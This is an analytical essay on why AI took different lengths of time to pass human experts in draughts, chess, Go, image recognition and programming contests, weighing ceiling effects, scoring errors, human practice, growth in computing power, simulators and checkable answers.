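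An overall score also averages abilities that now differ enormously within a single model. Claude Fable 5, for example, was very strong at programming but failed almost every question that required searching a picture systematically. Ability is similarly uneven within programming. OpenAI's system beat the world's best contest programmers, but only weeks later the lab judged that leading models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist at long tasks, many of which involve software. Contest problems are short and fully specified, while a change to a large program can take days and may depend on things nobody wrote down.

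Finally, the index covers models that outsiders can test, but Astra's ten results in August and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from unreleased models.

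## What happens when the best humans are already close to the ceiling?

If the best people perform a task almost perfectly, AI has to become almost perfect to match them and has little room to surpass them. This could explain why AI took decades to go from amateur to superhuman in some domains. But "ceiling" can mean three things. A task may have a best possible result, such as a guaranteed draw in draughts. Test scores may stop improving before anyone reaches that result. And people may stay far below both limits because hardly anyone practises the task.

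### What each ceiling predicts

Suppose that the error rate of the best program halves every T years. The span then depends on the error rates of a beginner and of the best human:

span = T × log₂(beginner's error / best human's error)

In the ImageNet contest, the winning program's error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25% in seven years, halving about every 1.9 years. The median untrained person in AI Impacts' test got 19% wrong, and Karpathy got 5.1% wrong. Going from 19% to 5.1% takes 1.9 halvings, or about 3.6 years, which is close to the usual figure of three years. If people had trained for years and cut their error to 1%, programs improving at the same rate would have taken about eight years to go from the untrained level to the best human level.

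When the best humans are close to a task's limit, the formula therefore predicts a long span and a small margin afterwards, because AI has few errors left to remove. It predicts a short span and a wide margin for tasks that people hardly practise. If the limit is in the scoring instead, progress appears to level off near the human score, which makes it hard to tell when, or whether, AI passed the best human. The formula assumes steady improvement, which is a poor description of some domains, including Go.

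### How close the champions were to perfect play

Among classic board games, draughts is the best example of a human near the task's limit. In 2007, Schaeffer's group weakly solved the game by finding how either side can guarantee at least a draw from the starting position. Marion Tinsley lost only about five games in four decades. Even a perfect opponent could not have gained much on him. Chinook won two of its 39 games against him in 1992. A program that won at that rate and drew every other game would score 52.6%, a lead of only 18 Elo points.

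The margin depended heavily on Tinsley. By 1997, after his death, Chinook's rating implied a score of 76% against the best living player. To score that without losing, a program has to win about half its games. Tinsley's successors were apparently much further from perfect play than he was, although Chinook's rating may not have measured the gap accurately.

Even with a perfect defence, a program could still get better at beating weaker players after the game was solved, as Grace (2020) notes. If several moves lead to a draw with perfect play, the solution does not show which is most likely to confuse a human opponent.

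In chess, the best humans were far below the limit. In July 2020 the leading engine was 676 rating points above the human record, and engines have improved since. Some engines that specialise in exploiting human mistakes can beat grandmasters even after starting the game without a knight. Programs gained rating points about as fast after passing Kasparov's level as before, which suggests that the limit didn't slow their progress from amateur to superhuman.

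Go's handicap system measures the gap more directly. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and among amateurs one stone makes up for roughly one rank. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, so it could easily suggest that people had caught up with AI.

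The time limits also favoured Shin Jin-seo. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo also had to stop calculating while he was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's account of the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The last well-known matches on even terms were AlphaGo's against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie.

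A two-stone head start is worth about 17 points of territory. Shin Jin-seo lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo made up about 12.5 points of his head start in one game and 5.5 in the other. The same play from an even start would have lost both games. These figures are only a rough guide to the gap, because he played to protect his lead. In the second game he chose a long standard sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. In the third he avoided fights and concentrated on secure territory.

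The match suggests that KataGo, at 20 seconds a move, is about two stones stronger than the best human. With more time it would probably be stronger. According to a South Korean newspaper that 观察者网 cites, KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten professionals who received two stones before the match, so its lead over most of them is more than two stones.

Nobody knows how far KataGo is from perfect play, but other evidence also suggests that perfect play is well above professional level. Facebook AI (2019) reported that its program ELF OpenGo stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves after less than 10% of its training. Its playing strength kept rising, and it eventually won 60% of its games against an earlier version that had beaten four leading professionals 20–0. Most of its training therefore went into finding better moves than professionals usually play.

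The range of human skill provides a scale for measuring an AI's lead over the best human. In chess, that range is 2,082 points, from a beginner's rating of 800 to the record of 2882. In Go, it is nearly 40 stones, from 30 kyu through the amateur dan ranks to the top professionals.

| Game | Program's lead over the best human | Lead as a share of the human range | Span (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 676 rating points (2020) | About a third | 49 |
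| Go | About two stones (2026) | About a twentieth | More than 30 |
| Draughts | About 18 rating points over Tinsley, for a program that never loses | Very small | 38 |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because one stone in Go makes far more difference between professionals than between beginners. Even so, if closeness to the limit determined how long AI took to go from amateur to superhuman, chess should have taken the least time of the three games, but it took the most. The limit explains why there was so little room above Tinsley, but not why some games took longer than others.

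Most tasks have no known limit near human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plans for AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It assumes that nothing fundamental will stop AI at the human level. The records in chess and Go support this assumption, though draughts shows that there can be exceptions. The paper adds that even AI with only human abilities could achieve more than people do if it used them at much greater speed and scale.

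### When the scoring hides a lead

If a test's answer key contains errors, even a perfect performer loses marks. Suppose 6% of the pictures in a test have the wrong label in the key and only one guess is allowed per picture. A program that recognised every picture correctly would score 94%.

Wrong labels can also hide a real lead completely. Suppose 60 of 1,000 pictures have wrong labels. A program recognises 98% of all the pictures, while a person recognises 95% of the 940 with correct labels. On those 940, the program gets 921 right and the person gets 893. On the other 60, the program nearly always names the real object and gets no credit. The person makes the same mistake as the labellers on half of them, perhaps by confusing two similar breeds of dog, and gets 30 marks. The person therefore scores 923 in total and the program about 921.

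| | Pictures correctly recognised | Pictures marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 923 | 923 |
| Program | 980 | 921 |

The program recognises 57 more pictures than the person but scores two marks lower.

The same 6% of wrong labels can also make a program look better than an equally accurate person. A program trained on pictures labelled by the same people may learn their usual mistakes. If it copies 30 of the 60 wrong labels and the person copies none, the program scores 951 and the person 893, even though each correctly recognises about 950 pictures.

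ImageNet's allowance of five guesses per picture reduces this problem, since the official label can be among the five even if it is not the best answer. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.25%, so at most 2.25% of the labels were impossible for a program to match. Wrong labels did not stop programs from beating Karpathy's 5.1% error, but they make it harder to tell how much better the programs were.

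Medical tests have a similar problem when the official diagnosis is the majority opinion of a panel. Suppose three specialists each judge 90% of photographs correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 97.2% of the time, so a perfect program would score 97.2%. Each specialist would agree with the majority 91% of the time, partly because their own vote counts towards it. The program's measured lead would be about 6 percentage points, although its true lead is 10.

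Specialists probably tend to miss the same faint signs, which makes their majority verdict less reliable than it would be if their mistakes were independent. A program that detects those signs would be marked down for false alarms when scored against that verdict. To show that the program is better than the specialists, researchers need an independent answer, such as a more detailed scan or the patient's later health. Scoring against specialists may be one reason it is so hard to say when programs surpassed them at detecting diabetic retinopathy.

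### When hardly anyone practises

Top chess players usually start as children and train for many years. Karpathy practised on 500 ImageNet pictures, or a little over eight hours at about a minute per picture.

Chess offers a way to estimate how much this matters. If nobody had ever studied the game seriously, the best human might have been no stronger than today's average tournament player. Programs went from beginner to that level in 11 years, between 1957 and 1968, but took 49 years to pass the actual best human. Even 11 years may be an overestimate, since an average tournament player has practised far more than eight hours.

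ImageNet programs also gained a wide margin after passing Karpathy, as we would expect on a task that people hadn't practised. By 2017 their error rate was less than half of his. The programs took at least eight years, instead of three, to pass the five trained people whom Shankar and colleagues tested. But that study also corrected how answers were marked, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from practice.

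AI can also cross the human range quickly when human standards are high. The finalists in programming contests have usually trained for years, yet language models went from middling amateur to better than all of them in about four and a half years. OpenAI Five took less than a year to go from beating amateur Dota 2 teams to beating the world champions, though under restricted rules. Humans' lack of practice probably shortened the ImageNet span, but even eight years is far shorter than the spans for chess and draughts.

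### Do people improve by studying AI?

The level of the best human can also rise. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scores 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo preferred. The score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the score is 97.

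The quality of professionals' play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose. Familiar moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points. Novel moves, meaning the first in each game to depart from every earlier game in the database, improved by about 1.1 points. Before 2016, novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones, but afterwards the difference was about 0.1.

Players improved mainly when they could see how the programs evaluated positions. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by South Korean Go professionals. The professionals' play barely changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, when they could study only the program's moves. It improved much more after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero let them see its estimate of each side's chances of winning and the moves it predicted would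 follow. Players who had no access to such programs during military service did not improve, but they may also have had less time to practise, so the programs may not explain the whole difference.

The gains might still be mostly memorisation. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that professionals have simply learned the programs' favourite opening patterns. Shin and colleagues had already tested this explanation. They found that play improved even on moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and also after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves not in the database.

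tuesdaybornwhale replies that these tests misunderstand how people memorise Go. Players learn patterns for one corner or side, not whole-board positions. One of the blogger's own practice games was new to a large database by move 7, but at move 36 both players were still following patterns they knew by heart. This is a good objection to using novelty as a sign of original thinking. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be a memorised alternative that is almost as good.

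The blog post also puts the end of the improvement too early, at move 60, after which it says most games are decided. The 2021 paper counts each player's moves separately and finds improvement over the first 50, or up to about move 100 of the game. That is nearly half of the average game in the data, which lasted 216 moves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) likewise found significant improvement across 749,190 professional moves, especially early in the game.

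The lack of measured improvement later in the game may partly be a ceiling effect. As tuesdaybornwhale points out, a one-point mistake can lower the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points in an even position, but hardly changes it when one side is far ahead. Many games are nearly decided in their later stages, so improvement there could fail to show up in a measure based on the chance of winning.

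Professional Go players now play the middle of the game differently. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since 2016, professionals have sustained more interdependent positions, closer to those in games between strong programs. But more complicated play is not necessarily better, and the professionals' error rate in balanced positions still rises through the late middlegame. The trend also began around 2008, when Go programs still played at an amateur level, so strong programs cannot have started it.

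So there is good evidence that human players' openings improved, but weaker evidence that they understand Go more deeply. Most of the measured improvement came after October 2017, when AI had already passed the best human, so it did not lengthen the time AI took to go from amateur to superhuman. Learning from AI could help people delay being overtaken only if AI became useful for training well before it surpassed them.

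## How much of the difference does computing power explain?

Computing power partly explains why AI took so much longer to cross the human range in chess than in programming contests, but nearness to perfect play does not. Chess programs got faster mostly at the pace of ordinary chips, whereas the computing power used to train a leading language model has lately grown about fivefold a year. If we count doublings of computing power instead of years, chess, Go and programming contests look much more alike. Stratego is a clear exception, because the program that overtook the best humans used far less computing power than the one before it.

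### A simple model of the span

Suppose that every doubling of computing power adds the same number of rating points. Then

span = W / (g × d + s)

where W is the width of the human range in rating points, g is the gain per doubling, d is the number of doublings a year, and s is the number of points a year that come from better software.

In chess, W is about 2,050 points, from a beginner's 800 to Kasparov's 2851. Grace puts the gain at 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. If computing power doubled every 1.5 to 2 years, the 49 years from 1957 to 2006 work out as follows:

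| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Points per doubling | 30 | 60 |
| Years per doubling | 2 | 1.5 |
| Doublings in 49 years | 24.5 | 32.7 |
| Points from hardware | 735 | 1,960 |
| Share of the human range | 36% | 96% |
| Span with no software progress | 137 years | 51 years |

On the low estimate, better software must have added another 27 points a year, and on the high estimate only 2. That range is too wide to be very useful, so it matters how many points each doubling of computing power added.

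### What a doubling was worth in chess

The figure of 30 to 60 points comes from tests of Rybka on different numbers of processors. Rybka was already about as strong as the best humans, and weaker programs gain more from extra speed. In the 1970s, one of Belle's designers played versions of the program against each other, each looking a different number of turns ahead. Each extra turn was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above 2000, according to Grace's 2013 survey. An extra turn requires about six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth about 77 points in that range.

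If each doubling of computing power added 77 points until 1980, when the best programs were rated around 2000, and 30 to 60 points after that, hardware contributed 1,280 to 2,220 points. The upper figure is more than the whole human range, so it must be too high. One likely reason is that matches between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* points out that Stockfish 13 was 631 points stronger than Stockfish 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests, but only 379 points stronger on a rating list that covers many engines.

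Deep Blue's designers expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 rating points, or 60 per doubling. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and the programs it tested gained 120 points on average. If the operating system accounted for about 30 of those points, each of the three doublings (one in speed and two in cores) added about 30.

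The longest record is in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, by Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, which covers 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Computing power grew by 38% a year, so the yearly gain associated with it was

242 × log₁₀(1.38) ≈ 34 points

The programs' total gain was 37.6 points a year. Thompson and his colleagues also report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Later programs had both faster hardware and better software, however, and a line that relates ratings to computing power alone includes the effects of both, so the data can't show that hardware was responsible for about nine-tenths of the progress. Thompson and his colleagues defend their causal reading by citing engineers' experiments, which show that extra computing power helps but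 not how much of the historical gain it produced.

The paper found a similar pattern outside games. For each tenfold increase in computing power, the error in three-day temperature forecasts in the United States fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and the accuracy of predicted protein shapes rose by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. The protein result is based on only five programs. Weather forecasters also gained satellites and better measurements during the same decades, so here too, computing power may not have caused all of the improvement. But in every field, steady improvement took exponential growth in computing power.

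### Separating hardware from software

A cleaner method is to run old software on new machines, or new software on old ones. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster over those years. Running Stockfish 3 with eight times the computing power raised its rating by 189 points. That is 50% of the gap between the two versions on the independent rating list and 30% of the gap in Stockfish's own tests.

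Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13. Software therefore contributed five of the eight doublings in effective compute, and hardware contributed the other three, or 38%. All these games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the balance may be different in slower games. The blogger also tried Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish 14, which shows that the gap is very large but doesn't measure it.

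The reverse experiment, running Stockfish 8 on old home computers, suggests that software played an even larger role. *Measuring hardware overhang* found that Stockfish's better software could make up for, at most, slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times less computing power. The advantage was smaller on the oldest machines because even a very good program can't do much with so few calculations.

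Grace concluded in 2013 that hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress in chess, but warned that the estimates were very noisy. Across the six areas in her survey, which included factoring large numbers and simulating physics, the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, which puts hardware's share between half and two-thirds. For the whole period in which chess programs went from amateur to superhuman, about half seems reasonable, with a larger share before 1980 and a smaller one since.

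Progress can't be divided exactly between hardware and software, because some software only helps on fast machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines this in language models. An earlier estimate was that ten years of algorithmic progress had reduced the computing power needed 22,000-fold, compared with a 32-fold gain from hardware. But for small models, trained with about 10^16 calculations, the reduction could be only about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from hardware. Most of the 22,000-fold reduction comes from methods that save more computing power as models grow. Without the growth in computing power, much of the apparent software progress would have made little difference.

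### Go and Hex

In Go, Thompson and his colleagues found a gain of 246 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 74 per doubling, almost exactly the same as in chess. But computing power grew faster in Go, doubling about every year since 1990, compared with about every 26 months in chess. Go programs also gained rating points 2.2 times as fast as chess programs, at 84 a year.

Go needed more computing power than chess. By the paper's rough count, AlphaGo had 75 times as many processors as Deep Blue, each about 100 times better, giving it 7,500 times the computing power, or about 13 doublings. At the pace of chess, those doublings would have taken 28 years, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

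Computing power explains only 49% of the variation in Go ratings, because progress sped up when Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006, and hardware had no comparable turning point. Programs went from about 8 kyu in 2000 to 6 kyu in 2006, then reached about 6 dan by 2015. One rank is worth about 50 rating points around 10 kyu, 100 around 1 dan and 200 around 7 dan, according to gennan in *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, a discussion on a Go forum. If the widths change evenly in between, programs gained only about 20 points a year before 2006 and about 130 a year from then until 2015. The new method also made extra computing power more useful, because a program could always run more playouts. In tests that Grace cites, doubling the number of playouts added around 100 points, though the gain shrank as the number grew.

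Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, excluded the effect of software progress by using the same method throughout. He trained many versions of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns only from self-play, to play Hex. In Hex, players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. On every board size he tried, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until the program approached perfect play. A program with twice the compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of the games.

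Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, but each tenfold increase in compute still improved play by the same amount. If compute doubled every two years, each step would delay perfect play by about 5.6 years. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

The gain per doubling varies between games, however. It was about 150 points in Hex, twice as much as in chess. Part of the difference may come from Jones's method, since his programs played only one another. Part may also come from draws, which often keep the stronger program from winning in chess but can't happen in Hex.

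A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* gives a rougher estimate for Go. The commenter guesses that near AlphaZero's strength, doubling the size of the neural network is worth about one handicap stone, and that if everyone trained extensively at Go, the range from an unusually weak player to the best might be only about ten stones. Crossing that range would take ten doublings, or a network about 1,000 times larger.

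The compute required would probably grow faster than that. If a network twice the size also trains on twice as many games, training takes four times the compute, so a network 1,000 times larger needs a million times as much. That is 20 doublings, or 20 years at the average pace in Go. If compute grew fivefold every year, it would take less than nine years. The guess of one stone fits the other evidence fairly well, since two doublings of compute at 74 points each are worth 148 points, or about three-quarters of a stone at 7 dan.

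Go ratings become much less reliable above the human level. Thompson and his colleagues give the October 2017 version of AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135, against 3800 for Shin Jin-seo. At 200 points a stone, that lead would be worth nearly seven stones, but Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in 2026 with a head start of two stones. Either a stone is worth far more than 200 points at that level, or ratings from games between programs exaggerate the programs' lead over people.

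### Language models

The computing power used to train leading language models has grown much faster than the computing power used for chess or Go did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, it doubles every 5.2 months.

Better software comes on top of this. Because Open Philanthropy treats effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, the doublings from each can be added together. Ho and colleagues estimated the software part from their common scale of benchmark results. They first looked at models of different sizes from the same family, which share most of their software, to find how much capability rises with compute alone. Then they measured how fast the best models improved beyond that. If capability rises by k for each unit of the natural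 logarithm of compute, and by Δb a year with compute held constant, a year of software progress is worth

e^(Δb/k)

times as much compute. For Meta's first LLaMA models, k was 0.18 and Δb was 0.30, which gives a factor of about five. The second LLaMA family gives about four. The uncertainty is large, with 95% intervals of 2 to 10 and 1 to 10.

With the first set of figures, a fivefold yearly increase in physical compute adds 0.18 × ln 5 = 0.29 units of capability a year, and software adds 0.30. Hardware's share is about half, as in Grace's estimate for chess. Together, hardware and software multiply effective compute by about 20 to 25 each year.

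Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, relates this growth to human skill by using standard deviations (SDs) within a profession. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute improves a model by about 1.2 SDs, and also allows three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SDs above the median, so going from the median to the best would take about 4.2 tenfold increases.

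On exams with a known spread of human scores, GPT-4 did about 1 SD better than GPT-3.5, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Greenblatt also estimates that the reasoning model o1 was about 1 SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about 1 SD better than o1, both on Codeforces and on AIME, a mathematics contest for American secondary-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt considers a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 plausible.

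The Codeforces results in OpenAI's paper support the average gain per step better than the gain from each individual step. If scores follow a bell curve, the models' percentiles correspond to 0.3, 1.2 and 2.9 standard deviations above the average competitor, so the first step added 0.9 standard deviations and the second added 1.7.

It is also unclear which compute to count. The tenfold increases apply to the reasoning stage of training, which comes after the much larger first stage of learning from text. Suppose that by o3 the two stages used equal compute, and that the first stage had not changed. The reasoning stage of o1-preview would then have been only 1% as large as the first stage, and the models would have gained 2.6 SDs between o1-preview and o3 while total training compute roughly doubled. That rate could not last, because a hundredfold increase in the reasoning stage adds so little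 to the total only when that stage starts out tiny.

Greenblatt describes his figure as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". AlphaGo Zero's training curve suggests 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase, although he read that off a graph of a single training run, and comparisons with human brain size give 2 to 6. He meant his figure mainly for a future period in which AI does all AI research, so applying it to the past goes beyond its main purpose.

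Even so, it gives a plausible timescale. If effective compute grows 20 to 25 times a year, it increases tenfold 1.3 to 1.4 times a year, which is worth about 1.6 SDs at Greenblatt's rate. AI would then go from the median professional to the best of two million in about three years. If a tenfold increase were worth only half as much, it would take about six. Language models took about four and a half years to go from middling competitor to superhuman in programming contests, but this is a weak test because Codeforces results are part of the evidence for the estimate.

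Training compute may not keep growing at its present rate. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a single training run takes up a growing share of the supply. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from longer runs. Epoch AI's *longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and projects that leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. AI would then take longer to cross a given stretch of the human range, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

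### Counting doublings instead of years

If computing power explained all the differences between domains, AI would need the same number of doublings of computing power to cross the same part of the human range in every domain. The table below starts each crossing at roughly the level of a middling competitor and uses the average growth rates for each field.

| Domain | Period | Years | Doublings a year | Total doublings |
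|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, from average tournament player | 1968 to 2006 | 38 | 0.46 | About 18 |
| Go, from about 6 kyu | 2006 to 2017 | 11 | 1.0 | About 11 |
| Programming contests, from middling competitor | 2022 to 2026 | 4.5 | 2.3 | About 10 |

AI took more than eight times as long to go from amateur to superhuman in chess as in programming contests, but fewer than twice as many doublings of computing power. Faster growth in computing power for programming contests therefore seems to account for most of the difference in years.

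The comparison is rough, partly because the chess figures measure computing power during play, while those for language models measure it during training. Jones found that the two can replace each other at a predictable rate in Hex, but nobody has established a rate between chess engines and language models. The average for Go probably understates growth in the last few years, when DeepMind used far more hardware than earlier teams had. The growth in computing power also depended on companies buying it, which they often did because a new method had made it worthwhile.

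ImageNet is poor evidence either way because the result depends so heavily on the choice of human standard. Even if the computing power of ImageNet programs had grown as fast as that of language models, it would have doubled only about seven times in the three years the crossing took by the usual standard. By the stricter standard, the crossing took at least eight years, and computing power could have doubled 18 or more times.

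Computing power doesn't explain progress in Stratego and poker well. Training the Stratego program Ataraxos cost hundreds of times less than training DeepNash would have at the same prices. Better methods therefore saved about nine doublings of computing power in three years and still produced a much stronger program. The poker program Pluribus also needed far less computing power than its predecessors, even though it faced five opponents instead of one.

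The pace can also change within a field while computing power grows at the same rate. In October 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI that helps researchers. The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

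## How much do simulators and checkable answers explain?

Ataraxos, which needed so little computing power to master Stratego, learned entirely by playing against itself in a simulator. A simulator is a program that reproduces a task well enough for an AI to practise it cheaply and many times. Language models can practise programming and mathematics in a similar way, because a program can often check their answers. Simulators and checkable answers help to explain why AI mastered some skills within a few years once researchers had suitable methods. They don't explain why chess and Go took decades, because programs could simulate both games perfectly from the start.

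### What practice in a simulator offers

Practice in a simulator is fast. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The feedback is also exact, because the rules determine who won. A program that learns by playing to win can also go beyond human examples, because it isn't copying experts' moves and the mistakes among them. If it keeps losing with a famous opening, it will stop using it.

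Andrej Karpathy describes this as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he writes that the environment has to be resettable (the AI can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (something scores those attempts). Board games meet these conditions almost perfectly. Surgery isn't resettable, because a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient from the same starting point.

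### How AlphaZero trained

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each possible move, and a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it learned from random starting weights and the rules alone:

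1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 800 simulations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried.
2. It records the share of simulations that went to each move, π, and picks its move at random in those proportions.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
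5. The updated network plays the next games.

The fourth step reduces the following quantity, where the sum runs over all moves and the last term discourages very large weights θ:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and gave a knight move a probability of 10%. Suppose also that the search then used 480 of its 800 simulations, or 60%, on that move, and the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, so training raises the value estimate towards 1. The second term pushes the probability of the knight move from 10% towards 60%.

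The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess, because it looks ahead and the simulator supplies the exact position after every move. The network then learns to choose that move without searching, which improves the next search.

| Game | Program that AlphaZero passed | Time to pass it | Full training | 100-game match after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 4 hours | 9 hours | 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish |
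| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Under 2 hours | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | The AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 8 hours | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against an early AlphaGo Zero |

The chess score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points over a program that was already far stronger than any human. AlphaZero also learned to play each of the twelve most popular human openings without seeing a human game. However, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so the first four hours of chess training would have taken one chip more than two years.

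### Checkable answers for language models

Reasoning models learn in a similar way from problems whose answers a program can check. *VAM* (2026) describes how the model DeepSeek-R1 learned from fixed rules about correctness and format, without human ratings. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, a program marks them, and the training procedure compares each mark with the group's average. If right attempts get 1 and wrong ones get 0, and two of eight are right, the average is 0.25. The right attempts are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely and that in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

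In programming, the checker is usually a set of tests. Yang (2026) points out in *LLM’s Verification Problem* that a program may be hard to write, but running it quickly shows whether it works. In mathematics, the checker can be an answer key or Lean. Lean checks every step of a proof, so it is more reliable than tests, which can miss a fault in a program. Someone still has to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

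A checker gives a learner less than a simulator does. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the difficulty adjusts automatically. With a checker, developers have to find problems that a language model can solve some of the time. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt ran to thousands of words. Models need to be fairly capable already before they can learn much from such results. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in training on text, and developers only later shifted towards reinforcement learning.

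### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. Five properties make a task easy to check:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
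- The check closely tracks how good the solution really is.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check, whereas a new diet is easy to propose but takes years to test. Wei adds that people can make tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or good tests in advance. He also thinks the speed of checking explains why AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

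His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, so there are few on which the law could fail. A fairer test would compare progress on tasks that differ in how easy they are to check.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, and that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where the law would predict a speed-up. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it is also scored by a program, which checks how accurately the code that models write classifies data. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models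 for WeirdML's conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. If so, a task also has to resemble what developers train on for progress to speed up. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a moderate speed-up.

METR compares domains by time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. In software, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in other domains, but starting from very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every seven months, a domain whose horizon is 100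 times shorter than another's is 6.6 doublings behind, or almost four years.

Ease of checking may therefore affect how far AI has got in a domain more than how fast it is improving there. But this comparison has the same weakness as Wei's, because METR can only measure a trend where it can score the work. How far AI has got can also differ between domains for reasons unrelated to checking. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* cites Tamay Besiroglu's observation that chess programs would have had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s.

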